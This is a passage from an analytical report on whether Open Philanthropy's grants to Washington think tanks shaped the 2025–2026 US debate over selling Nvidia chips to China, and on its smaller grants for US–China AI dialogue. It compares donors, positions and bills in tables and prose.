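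The timing does not prove that the gifts caused the change. Matheny became president in 2022, ChatGPT appeared that November, and the first gift arrived five months later. Any of the three could have turned RAND towards AGI, and Matheny would probably have done so with money from other sources. The government was also interested in AI catastrophe. In 2022 Congress passed a law on global catastrophic risks, and the Department of Homeland Security paid RAND for the assessment that followed. That assessment, RAND (2024), covered AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and severe climate change.

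Even so, government clients and donors have funded different work. Recent titles from RAND's National Security Research Division concern repairs to damaged destroyers, defence requirements, space, China's science strategy and the abilities of language models, which are subjects that suit a military client. RAND's exercises and strategies for a world with AGI come mostly from centres where its staff choose the questions and donors help to fund the research.

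The money probably affected RAND most by giving nuclear strategists, economists and a philosopher time to write about a technology that few government offices were yet paying them to study. Their conclusions varied too much for the donors to have dictated them. Vermeer doubted that AI could kill everyone, Heim defended chip controls, and Frelinger and Mueller wanted neither to win the race nor to slow it. But all of them treated very powerful AI as a serious matter for national security. Researchers who expected AI to be an ordinary technology had less reason to join them.

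## The 2025–2026 dispute over selling Nvidia chips to China

Between January 2025 and December 2026 the US government repeatedly changed its policy on which Nvidia chips other countries, above all China, could buy. Most Washington think tanks that work on technology took a position, and they had very different donors. Unlike the earlier cases, the dispute therefore lets us compare think tanks that Open Philanthropy paid to work on AI with others that relied mainly on companies, older foundations or governments. If Open Philanthropy's money produced support for chip controls, its grantees should have supported them more often than the other think tanks, or for different reasons.

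### From the diffusion rule to the H200

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 let eighteen close allies buy advanced chips almost freely and capped sales to a middle tier of about 120 other countries. For most of them, the cap came to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2027. Officials wanted to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through third countries and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied states.

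The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biden's 2023 order had used the same threshold. Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker, had proposed such controls in 2023, and the rule was the closest the government came to adopting them. The resemblance proves little, since an official who worried only about Chinese espionage would also want to keep such models from leaving the country.

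The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, had called for a change in policy. Its *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* objected that the middle tier included friendly countries such as Israel, India and Singapore, and that capping their purchases would open those markets to Chinese suppliers.

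In April, the administration banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit within the earlier limits. Nvidia reported a cost of $5.5 billion. By July the administration had changed its mind, and in August it let the sales go ahead in return for 15% of the revenue. The Chinese government then discouraged its own companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and approved sales of the H200, the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, but kept the ban on the newer Blackwell chips. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), the administration limited sales to China to half the number sold to American customers, required sellers to check that buyers were not military, and took 25% of the price. By late February 2026 Nvidia had not delivered any. According to Faisal's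 *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence by December 2026, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

### The bills in Congress

Some members of Congress tried to stop the loosening before the H200 decision. In the autumn of 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, attached his GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority, to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Nvidia and the White House opposed it, and Congress dropped it that December. That month the Republican Pete Ricketts and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed the SAFE Chips Act, which would have frozen the existing limits for 30 months. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress power over chip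 licences. Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a Senate version in February 2026, and in July Banks got it into the Senate's next defence bill, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports.

In November 2026 a scandal improved the bills' chances. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. According to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), she had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, spoke of a developing consensus on limiting exports. Huang returned to his post eleven days after resigning. He told the Senate Banking Committee that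 Nvidia had not knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them to China (CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026)).

On 3 December, shortly before Huang testified, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to add three bills to the defence bill. Scott's approval was the last one the sponsors needed.

| Bill | What it would do | Similar earlier proposal from a body Open Philanthropy funded |
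|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; limit Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad; give Congress 30 days to block other licences | None as strict on chips in the early CSET papers |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced chips sent abroad | A register of chips and random inspections, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy |
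| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allies to adopt matching rules | Saif Khan's plans at CSET for joint controls on the machines |

None of the three was law on 5 December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted an advocate who, before news of Scott's approval, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65%. Darrell West of Brookings expected Trump to sign a defence bill containing them, because Trump wants its military spending.

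### The case for selling

David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser when Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, argued that selling American chips there would hold back Huawei, which makes the main Chinese alternative. Chinese developers write their software for the chips they use, so the longer they use Nvidia's, the harder it is to switch. The Washington Post's *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports* reports that Sacks and his colleagues wanted to keep Chinese customers "addicted". He also wanted to "flood the zone" by spreading American technology as widely as possible.

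Nvidia's commercial argument overlaps with this. Chip companies recover the high cost of each new design through sales, so a company that loses China has less to spend on the next generation, while its Chinese rivals gain a protected home market. This was ITIF's main reason for opposing the chip controls. ITIF also cited Huawei's rapid progress, and expected Huawei's next chip to match Nvidia's H100 at 60% to 70% of the price. In *Trump takes a new cut of American tech profits*, Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly argued that controls give Chinese companies an "imperative" to make their own chips, which they would then sell to other countries.

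The day after the H200 decision, four fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) answered these arguments in CFR's *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*. Chris McGuire, who had helped design the 2022 controls, accepted Sacks's aim but not his method. He defined American technology as American chips in American data centres running American models, and argued that selling the chips to a Chinese cloud company helps it run Chinese models and offer them abroad at a low price. Michael Horowitz said that in every other industry over the past 20 to 30 years, foreign sales had failed to drive out Chinese producers. Rush Doshi doubted that the sales would pay for more American innovation, because the same Taiwanese factories make chips for both markets and Nvidia could already sell all it made to American buyers.

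Jessica Brandt suggested renting China computing power instead of selling it chips. The United States could end a rental or bargain at each renewal, and American cloud companies would earn money along with Nvidia. Her proposal is close to what Khan and Carrick Flynn wanted in 2020, when they hoped to keep China as a dependent customer. It conflicts with the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to close off remote access.

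The evidence since then has favoured the critics on some points and neither side on others. Sacks's theory could work only if China wanted the chips, but Beijing preferred Chinese ones, so the sales were far too small to make anyone dependent. For the same reason, the approval did not lead to the huge sales of H200s that McGuire feared.

ITIF's forecast about Huawei looks too optimistic. McGuire said Huawei would not have a chip as capable as the H200 until 2028, and that its 2026 chip would be worse than its 2025 one. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who worked on technology policy under Trump, wrote that Huawei's latest chip still lagged behind the H100 of 2022, and that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. ITIF also described the H20 as comparable to the H100. That is fair for memory, which matters most for running a finished model, but the H20 has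 less than a sixth of the H100's processing power, which matters most for training.

Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said that money was not his company's difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Hashim (2025) used this remark to argue against the H20 decision in *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again*. Helen Toner of CSET had argued in January 2025 that revoking the chip controls would be a "huge victory" for China (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip*).

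The long-run argument remains open. China put $47.5 billion into a new fund for its chip industry in 2024, after similar funds in 2014 and 2019. The 2014 fund came eight years before the controls, so Beijing was already seeking independence, though the controls may have made Chinese companies more willing to cooperate. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, believes they did. He argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the United States is creating the rival it fears, and that its chip controls have to spread to more and more of the digital economy to work at all.

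### Nvidia's charge against the "doomers"

Nvidia also attacked the people behind the GAIN AI Act, a Republican proposal. According to the New York Times report *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*, the company presented the act as the product of left-wing paranoia spread by AI "doomers". Nvidia had up to $50 billion of sales to China at stake over the following year. Its campaign shocked Republicans who supported the act, which Banks called an "America First amendment".

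In effect, Nvidia combined the two criticisms of effective altruism by claiming that people want to keep chips from China because they fear catastrophe. Some people do argue for denying China chips on safety grounds, but few members of Congress gave that reason. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix 2026), Scott says that there "will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence", and Warren talks about the Chinese military. Warren also wants to restrain AI development in general, but she treated that separately from chip exports, saying that nobody she had met wanted China's military to have the technology, whatever their view of regulation.

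Those who wanted to sell the chips framed AI as a race equally often. ITIF argued that American companies could not achieve "AI dominance" without foreign markets. Sacks wanted American technology to spread everywhere. Both sides therefore wanted the United States to beat China but disagreed about whether to sell it the chips.

### The Brookings argument about superintelligence

The February 2026 Brookings commentary explains most clearly what the case for the controls depends on. It starts from a Foreign Affairs article by Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who asked whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or stop improving for a long time. They favoured tighter controls on every part of the chip supply chain if superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, and China is racing towards it. Sullivan called the H200 sale "nuts".

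The Brookings commentary accepts that a blockade would be worth its cost if superintelligence were a few years away and needed the best chips, because delaying China by a few years would let American companies reach it first and gain a permanent advantage. But it denies that superintelligence is that close. It argues that AI progress had slowed to modest gains on benchmarks, that models had become hard to tell apart, and that Zhipu, a Chinese company, had built a strong one entirely on Chinese chips. In its view, the controls would therefore give Huawei the largest chip market and protect nothing of similar value.

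Models improved sharply during 2026 instead of reaching the plateau that the commentary's argument assumed. Anyone who accepts its conditional argument should therefore now favour stricter controls than the commentary recommended.

The conditional is too strong, because controls can be justified even if superintelligence is not imminent, as long as it is likely enough. Suppose a blockade costs American companies 10 units and a lead in superintelligence is worth 200. The blockade is then worthwhile if it has more than a 5% chance of securing that lead. The controls may also be worth having without superintelligence. Horowitz's case rests on the Chinese military, which he said was preparing to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027 and which, according to CSET's research, was eager to obtain Nvidia's chips. Ordinary improvements in targeting or logistics would matter in such a war. The commentary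 addresses this only through the rule that sellers must check their buyers.

The Brookings commentary and the CFR fellows said little about whether American companies could control what they build, or what a rival might do if shut out. An argument about AI catastrophe would have started with those questions. This suggests that mainstream think tanks had adopted the idea of superintelligence without the fears that usually go with it.

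### What the think tanks recommended and who paid them

The table compares nine institutions. Their scholars write under their own names, so where an institution has no position, the table gives that of a named person or group of authors.

| Institution | Position on chips for China | Main reason | Relevant funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | Enforce the controls better and build safeguards into chips | Smuggling and other security risks | Good Ventures, $3.45 million in 2023–2024; Pentagon contractors, $6.7 million in 2019–2023 |
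| Institute for Progress | Against selling the H200 or Blackwell chips | The American lead in computing power | Open Philanthropy |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Find and stop smuggling | Controls fail if nobody enforces them | Open Philanthropy |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Strengthen enforcement | Keeping military-grade chips from adversaries | Open Philanthropy, $240,597 for this work |
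| CSET | Toner opposed revoking the controls | Chinese developers need the chips | Open Philanthropy, $105 million up to 2021; Nvidia, under $15,000 in 2025 |
| CSIS | Divided; Emily Harding wants closer scrutiny of exports | Chinese companies have copied the technology | Five defence companies and Qualcomm, $250,000 or more each; Nvidia, $50,000–$99,999; Open Philanthropy, under $50,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Four fellows opposed the H200 sale | Military use and the lead in computing power | Nvidia, Qualcomm, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman are corporate members |
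| Brookings | One commentary favoured looser controls | Superintelligence did not look close | Google.org and Amazon, $500,000–$999,999 each in late 2025 |
| ITIF | Sell chips commercially; restrict chipmaking machines | Revenue pays for innovation | Technology companies |

CSIS and CFR provide the best test of whether chip companies' money bought opinions. CSIS's *Corporations* lists Qualcomm in its top band, ASML, Samsung and the American arm of SK, which owns a large maker of memory chips, in the next, and Nvidia, Infineon and the Semiconductor Industry Association below them. Together, those seven gave at least $700,000. CSIS's *Foundation and Nonprofit* lists Open Philanthropy in the lowest band, which stops at $49,999, so the chip industry gave at least fourteen times as much. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn gives much of his money, gave between $100,000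 and $249,999. Yet Harding said that some policymakers felt misled by the argument that chip sales would hold China back, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026). Her colleague James Lewis has documented export controls that backfired, so both views come from a think tank with one set of donors.

CFR's fellows were more united against Nvidia, which CFR's *Corporate Members* (2026) lists as a member. Membership costs $50,000 to $100,000, according to CFR's *Corporate Membership*. That is a small sum for either party, and it did not keep four fellows from condemning the decision Nvidia most wanted. Defence companies give CFR more, $2,095,000 according to InfluenceWatch's *Council on Foreign Relations*. They would gain little directly from a ban on H200 sales, but they have a general interest in rivalry with China and may prefer institutes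 that take that rivalry seriously.

Brookings depends on a wide range of donors. Its *BI FY25 2nd half Contributor Update* (2026) lists the MacArthur Foundation and Arnold Ventures among those above $2 million. Google and Amazon, which also give to Brookings, design their own AI chips and compete with Nvidia, so their gifts do not obviously favour Nvidia's sales to China. Brookings also co-published Khan and Flynn's case for withholding chipmaking machines from China in 2020, and it evidently did not impose a position on either occasion.

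### CNAS, from militarised AI to smuggled chips

Since 2017, Open Philanthropy has funded CNAS, a security think tank close to the Democratic Party's foreign-policy establishment, at first by supporting the work of named researchers. In September 2021 it gave $101,187 for a working group on reducing the risks of military AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI*. A grantmaker trying to stir up rivalry with China would probably not have chosen that subject.

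The sums then grew. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc* lists two grants from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024 totalling $3,452,529, more than any other foundation gave between 2019 and 2024. That is about $1.7 million a year, or roughly an eighth of the $13.8 million budget that Impala's *Center for a New American Security Inc* reports for 2024. Defence contractors gave $6,665,000 from 2019 to 2023, about $1.3 million a year, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, and the American government gave almost $4 million. If CNAS tried to please its funders, it had several to consider. It tells companies that corporate partners gain access to its experts and help to shape policy conversations (CNAS).

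Its chip work began in earnest in 2023. That October, Tim Fist of CNAS and Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published a working paper, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, which examined how restricted chips could reach China through shell companies and third countries. In a June 2025 paper, they estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggled sales go unreported, but the paper gave officials an estimate of the problem's size. Huang acknowledged to the Senate in December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

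*Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed in January 2024 to use the chips themselves for enforcement. Chips already contain security functions that check whether their software is genuine. Engineers could extend these to verify roughly where a chip is, report what kind of computation it is running, or slow it down unless its owner renews a licence. A government could then sell chips more widely and still punish misuse. The same functions could let rival states check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI, so the idea appeals both to people who want cooperation with China and to those who want to deny it chips.

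Nvidia's defenders have noticed this CNAS work. *英伟达听证会背后，Anthropic派系的五年围猎* (Sleepy 2026), a Chinese article hostile to the controls, cites a CNAS report for the points that the United States could achieve much of the benefit alone because American companies dominate the market, and that Nvidia's existing security functions were a valuable place to start. Nvidia has since moved some way in this direction, announcing just before the December hearing that cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its processor-tracking software.

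CNAS also wrote directly about AI catastrophes. In *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Bill Drexel and Withers explained to security officials how AI might cause disasters through new capabilities, technical failures, its use in complex systems and the conditions in which companies and states develop it. A year earlier, Drexel and Hannah Kelley had argued in Foreign Affairs that China was especially likely to cause an AI catastrophe because its government has a record of hiding accidents and pressing ahead. That argument links hawkishness on China to concern about catastrophe more closely than anything CSET or RAND published, because if China is the most dangerous developer, slowing it is a safety measure. It also gives American readers a comfortable reason to worry about Chinese laboratories rather than their own, although the most capable systems were American.

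CNAS had warned about China's technology for years and had plenty of other funding for that work. It produced its series of papers on enforcing chip rules and its primer on AI catastrophe only after the larger grants. The foundation therefore probably influenced what CNAS worked on more than what it thought of China.

### Grants for chip work

Open Philanthropy's intention is plain in its $240,597 grant to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank founded in California. In May 2025, IST announced that the grant would support a project to find out why the chip controls were failing and to design better enforcement. IST's *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy* (2025) takes the controls for granted and speaks of closing gaps that "malicious actors" exploit. The researchers could reach different conclusions about methods, but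 they could hardly conclude that the policy was a mistake.

IST had worked on AI and national security since 2017, and it already had a programme on competing with China in biotechnology, quantum technology and energy. The grant added chips to that work. The funder appears to have steered the choice of subject and selected an institution that would treat it in the expected way.

The grant is more informative about Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser had been ambivalent about the chip controls in 2023, but two years later his foundation was paying specifically to make them work. It had gone beyond tolerating hawkish conclusions among its grantees to funding the enforcement of one of the best-known hawkish policies of the decade. The grant was about a twentieth of the $5 million that, according to Banks, Nvidia spent on lobbying against his bill.

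The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is closest to effective altruism. It began inside Rethink Priorities, a research group that grew out of the movement, and started working on chip smuggling in 2023, when Grunewald and Michael Aird proposed a register of chips and random inspections to confirm where they were. Inspecting a small random sample each year is very likely to catch a smuggler who has sold a large share of his chips. If a tenth of the chips are missing, 20 random checks have a 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, chance of finding at least one missing chip. The proposal would take very little money and doesn't depend on an embargo or a belief in superintelligence.

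The Institute for Progress had another motive. Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp founded it to speed up science and economic growth, and it has pressed for skilled immigration and faster building permits, so it is hard to describe as afraid of technology. The day before Trump approved H200 sales, it published an estimate that the chip was almost six times as powerful as the H20, which news agencies quoted when they reported the decision. Earlier that autumn it had opposed sales of Blackwell chips, arguing that they would wipe out much of the American lead in computing power.

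Some of the same people worked across these institutions. Fist wrote about smuggling at CNAS and then led technology policy at the Institute for Progress. Aarne and Grunewald, who are credited on the CNAS papers, worked for IAPS. A congressional aide who found the same conclusions at three think tanks might have thought each had reached them separately, when a handful of colleagues with one main funder had reached them together. Open Philanthropy may have influenced the debate most by making a small group's views look like broad agreement.

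### What support for the controls followed

Every organisation in the table with a large grant from Open Philanthropy favoured keeping or strengthening the chip controls. RAND came closest to being an exception, with the paper that recommended recalibrating the controls to help American open models. Everyone who argued publicly for selling the chips, including staff at ITIF and R Street, worked outside these organisations. So a think tank's funder helps predict its position.

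Opposition to the H200 sale extended beyond the grantees. The CFR fellows also opposed it, as did conservative institutes with a long record of wariness about China. Scissors and Wong (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute argued in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while it protected loopholes for China. Feith, at Hudson, credited the controls with widening Nvidia's lead over Huawei. Anyone who knew only that a person was a security expert in Washington would usually have been right to guess that they opposed the sale.

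Belief that AGI is near explains some of the remaining differences. McGuire's case rests on scaling, and the Brookings commentary reached the opposite conclusion by rejecting it. But neither position depended on a view about AGI. Horowitz and Warren argued from ordinary military dangers, and ITIF opposed the chip controls without discussing superintelligence. Belief in near AGI also didn't always lead people to support denying China chips, because someone who thinks AGI is close may fear a cornered China more than one with plenty of chips.

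Their earlier views of China are a better guide to their positions on chip sales than their funding is. Doshi published a book in 2021 arguing that China had a long-term plan to displace American power, and he and McGuire both worked on China policy under Biden. Feith helped restrict technology sales to China in Trump's first term. Banks and Ricketts were hawks before the GAIN AI Act. None of them needed a grant to oppose the sales, and some had designed the policy they were defending.

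Sleepy instead argues that Anthropic's circle was behind almost every restriction on Nvidia since 2021. The dates are suggestive. On 2 December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, by then Anthropic's head of national security policy, asked a subcommittee under Ricketts to keep H200-class chips out of China, and two days later Ricketts proposed the SAFE Chips Act. On 10 February 2026 Dario Amodei met Warren, who then announced the Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act with Banks. Two days after the meeting, Anthropic made the first of two $20 million donations to Public First, a political group whose Republican arm later spent more than $260,000 to help Ricketts win re-election.

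Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping chips from its Chinese competitors, and Mueller observed the same of the leading AI companies. But Mast had introduced the House bill in December, before the meeting with Warren, and Congress had spent the autumn on the GAIN AI Act. Chhabra had argued for coordinated limits on chip sales in 2020, a year before Anthropic existed. Anthropic's lobbying probably helped the bills, whose sponsors already agreed with the company, but it is hard to show that it did more. This lobbying is also separate from Open Philanthropy's grants, although Dustin Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic and funded the grants.

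The grantees' distinctive work was on a practical method for tracking chips after export, which they had spent two years developing before the Chip Security Act appeared in 2025. Members of Congress needed such a method, but they did not need a think tank to tell them to ban Blackwell chips. Even without this work, the smuggling cases would have pushed Congress towards some kind of tracking.

Support for controls on chipmaking machines is so broad that the funder deserves little credit for it. CSET made the detailed case for restricting the machines in papers published from 2019 to 2021, and the MATCH Act would extend the restrictions. ITIF thinks the chip controls have failed from the start, but it supports the machine controls because it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish".

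## Money for cooperation with China and for criticism of the race

While Open Philanthropy was paying analysts to improve the chip controls, it was also paying people who wanted American and Chinese experts to discuss AI. It later became the main funder of a publication that blamed Silicon Valley for the idea of a race. A foundation that wanted only rivalry with China would not have made these grants. Their size, timing and effects determine how much they weaken the charge of hawkishness.

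### Grants for dialogue and for the study of China

Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In March 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $597,717 for two years of research on international AI governance, led by Sheehan. A second two-year grant, in April 2025, extended his research to the leading AI companies, according to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)*. Carnegie received the second grant through an open request for proposals.

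The Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Chinese and Western scientists try to agree on the dangers of AI and what to do about them. The forum began as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, and later became independent, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Good Ventures records two Open Philanthropy grants to the forum. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) received two smaller sums. Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI Accident Risk and Technology Competition* records one, a planning grant. The other appears in Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI and Strategic Stability*, an entry the site marks as having failed its source check.

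| Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie, 2022 | $597,717 | International AI governance, led by Sheehan |
| Carnegie, 2025 | $443,732 | International AI governance and frontier AI companies, led by Sheehan |
| Safe AI Forum | $1,167,513 in two grants | Its work on AI policy |
| Stanford CISAC | $67,000 | Possible projects on AI accidents amid technological competition |
| Stanford CISAC | $365,361 | Hypothetical scenarios about AI and strategic stability |

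The total is $2,641,323. None of the announcements mentions China, so the link to China rests on Sheehan's specialism and the Forum's best-known activity. Open Philanthropy had earlier funded work explicitly about China, but outside AI. It gave Carnegie $613,380 to study Chinese and Indian views of the risks of biotechnology, partly through Carnegie's centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — Work on India and China* records another $100,000 in 2015, filed under global health and development.

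The table leaves out two other organisations that look like candidates. One is the Wilson Center, which received $400,000 for seminars on AI policy and $291,214 to pilot a training programme, both recorded by Open Philanthropy, and then $2,011,251 to run the programme. Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)* gives the aim as better access to technical expertise for congressional staff and other policymakers, which is neither dialogue with China nor hawkishness. The three grants total slightly more than everything in the table.

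Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, has no known grant from the foundation. Its founder, Brian Tse, is an affiliate of GovAI, which the foundation supports, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025). His affiliation does not show that the foundation paid for Concordia's work.

### How the sums compare with the chip grants

Among grants with an explicit purpose, $2.64 million went to cooperation with China and far less to chip controls. The foundation gave $240,597 to the Institute for Security and Technology for work on enforcing the controls. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — Compute Strategy Workshop* lists another $50,532 from the foundation for a workshop on compute governance, whose stated aim was to reduce existential risk, not to hold back China. Even with the workshop included, cooperation received about nine times as much as chip controls.

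But the best-known work on chips came from institutions with broad grants. CSET received $105 million and RAND $32 million. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* records $5,149,398 over three years for CNAS, almost twice the total in the table. Together the three received about $142 million. If they spent 2% of it arguing for chip controls, that matched all the money for cooperation. They probably spent a good deal more, and counting grants to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Institute for Progress would widen the gap.

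The same broad grants also paid for CSET's research on how little China was spending on AI, and for RAND papers that rejected the idea of a short race. Some of the $142 million should therefore count as money for criticism of the race, but no public accounts divide it by subject. The figures do support the conclusion that the foundation funded cooperation separately and on a small scale, while its largest AI policy grants went to institutions with much closer ties to the Pentagon than to Beijing.

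### What the dialogues produced

The International Dialogues are "track 2" diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks between people outside government who report back to officials. Founders Pledge, a charity close to effective altruism, makes the case for funding the Dialogues in *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI*. It argues that a country unsure of its rival's progress will prepare for the worst. In the late 1950s, for example, American experts believed that the Soviet Union had a large stock of intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 American intelligence found that the Soviets had only four, against roughly forty American ones.

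Founders Pledge also cites the Pugwash Conferences, where Cold War scientists discussed arms control before governments signed treaties on it. It acknowledges that participants may lie or spy, and that news of a rival's progress could make a race worse. But it argues that both governments already know how valuable AI is, so more information will usually calm them. This holds only when the information is reassuring, and a Chinese scientist who learned in 2026 how quickly American models were improving might reasonably go home more worried.

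Unlike Open Philanthropy's grant announcements, those of Founders Pledge name the United States and China. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 for a Brookings dialogue between American and Chinese experts on military AI, and €115,000 for another on AI and biological weapons. It also recommended FAR.AI to donors when the International Dialogues were still a FAR.AI project. The International Dialogues also receive money from outside the effective-altruist movement. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 for them in 2025 and 2026.

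Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* names some of the participants, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu. They first met in Britain in 2023. At their 2024 meeting in Beijing they proposed "red lines" for AI developers, including a rule that no system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. Later that year, in Venice, they called for national AI safety authorities. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Chinese and foreign scientists signed a similar statement in Shanghai in July 2025.

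These statements are not binding, but Chinese officials have used similar language. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* describes a warning against unrestrained competition in AI that one of China's seven most senior officials gave at Davos in 2025. By October 2026, *AI Safety in China* was discussing the next steps in talks on AI between the two governments after a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. The scientists may have made it easier for officials to discuss the subject, but the two presidents have many other reasons to meet, and there is no evidence that the dialogues led to the talks.

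### Who spread the story of a race

In May 2026 Transformer, a publication about AI policy, published Yi-Ling Liu's history of how Washington came to frame AI as a race with China. She drew largely on *When the Chips are Down*, a paper she wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder and also supports the Tarbell Center, where Liu was a resident journalist. She disclosed both connections and discussed the foundation in her history.

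Liu begins in 2017, when China's government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) likewise notes that some Americans saw the plan as the start of a new technological competition. The defence contractor Booz Allen and CSIS soon compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. Also in 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch". All of this happened before Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CSET in January 2019.

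Liu then describes how companies cited competition with China to resist regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese firms get ahead. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the same argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and linked China to every policy the company wanted, including looser copyright rules.

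Defence companies had a financial interest in claims that China was outspending the United States on AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and the data company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In this case the foundation was funding research that contradicted the contractors' claims, through CSET's work on Chinese spending.

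Liu gives the foundation a larger role under Biden. She names a cluster of people and institutions that appear to have influenced his administration, including Eric Schmidt, CSET and RAND, and points out that Open Philanthropy funded the last two and the Horizon fellowships. People in these circles began to tell a more specific story, in which AGI would come soon and suddenly and whoever built it first would dominate permanently. Dario Amodei's entente strategy and *Situational Awareness* both date from this period. In the latter, a 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants. He then started a hedge fund, now worth more than $1.5 billion, that invests in energy and chips.

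The foundation thus contributed little to the general idea of a technological race with China. It contributed more to the narrower idea of a race to AGI, through the people it supported, although Altman was already promoting that idea in 2017. The distinction matters because the general idea has lasted better. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI under Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, while the administration's 2025 AI plan opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Politicians in both parties use similar language. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

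Liu's evidence shows who used the story better than it shows who persuaded Washington to believe it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told her it was an open secret that anyone could get something done in Washington by attaching the word China to it. If so, the companies were partly telling politicians what they already wanted to hear. Anthropic also used the story to argue for chip controls, while Nvidia used it to argue against them.

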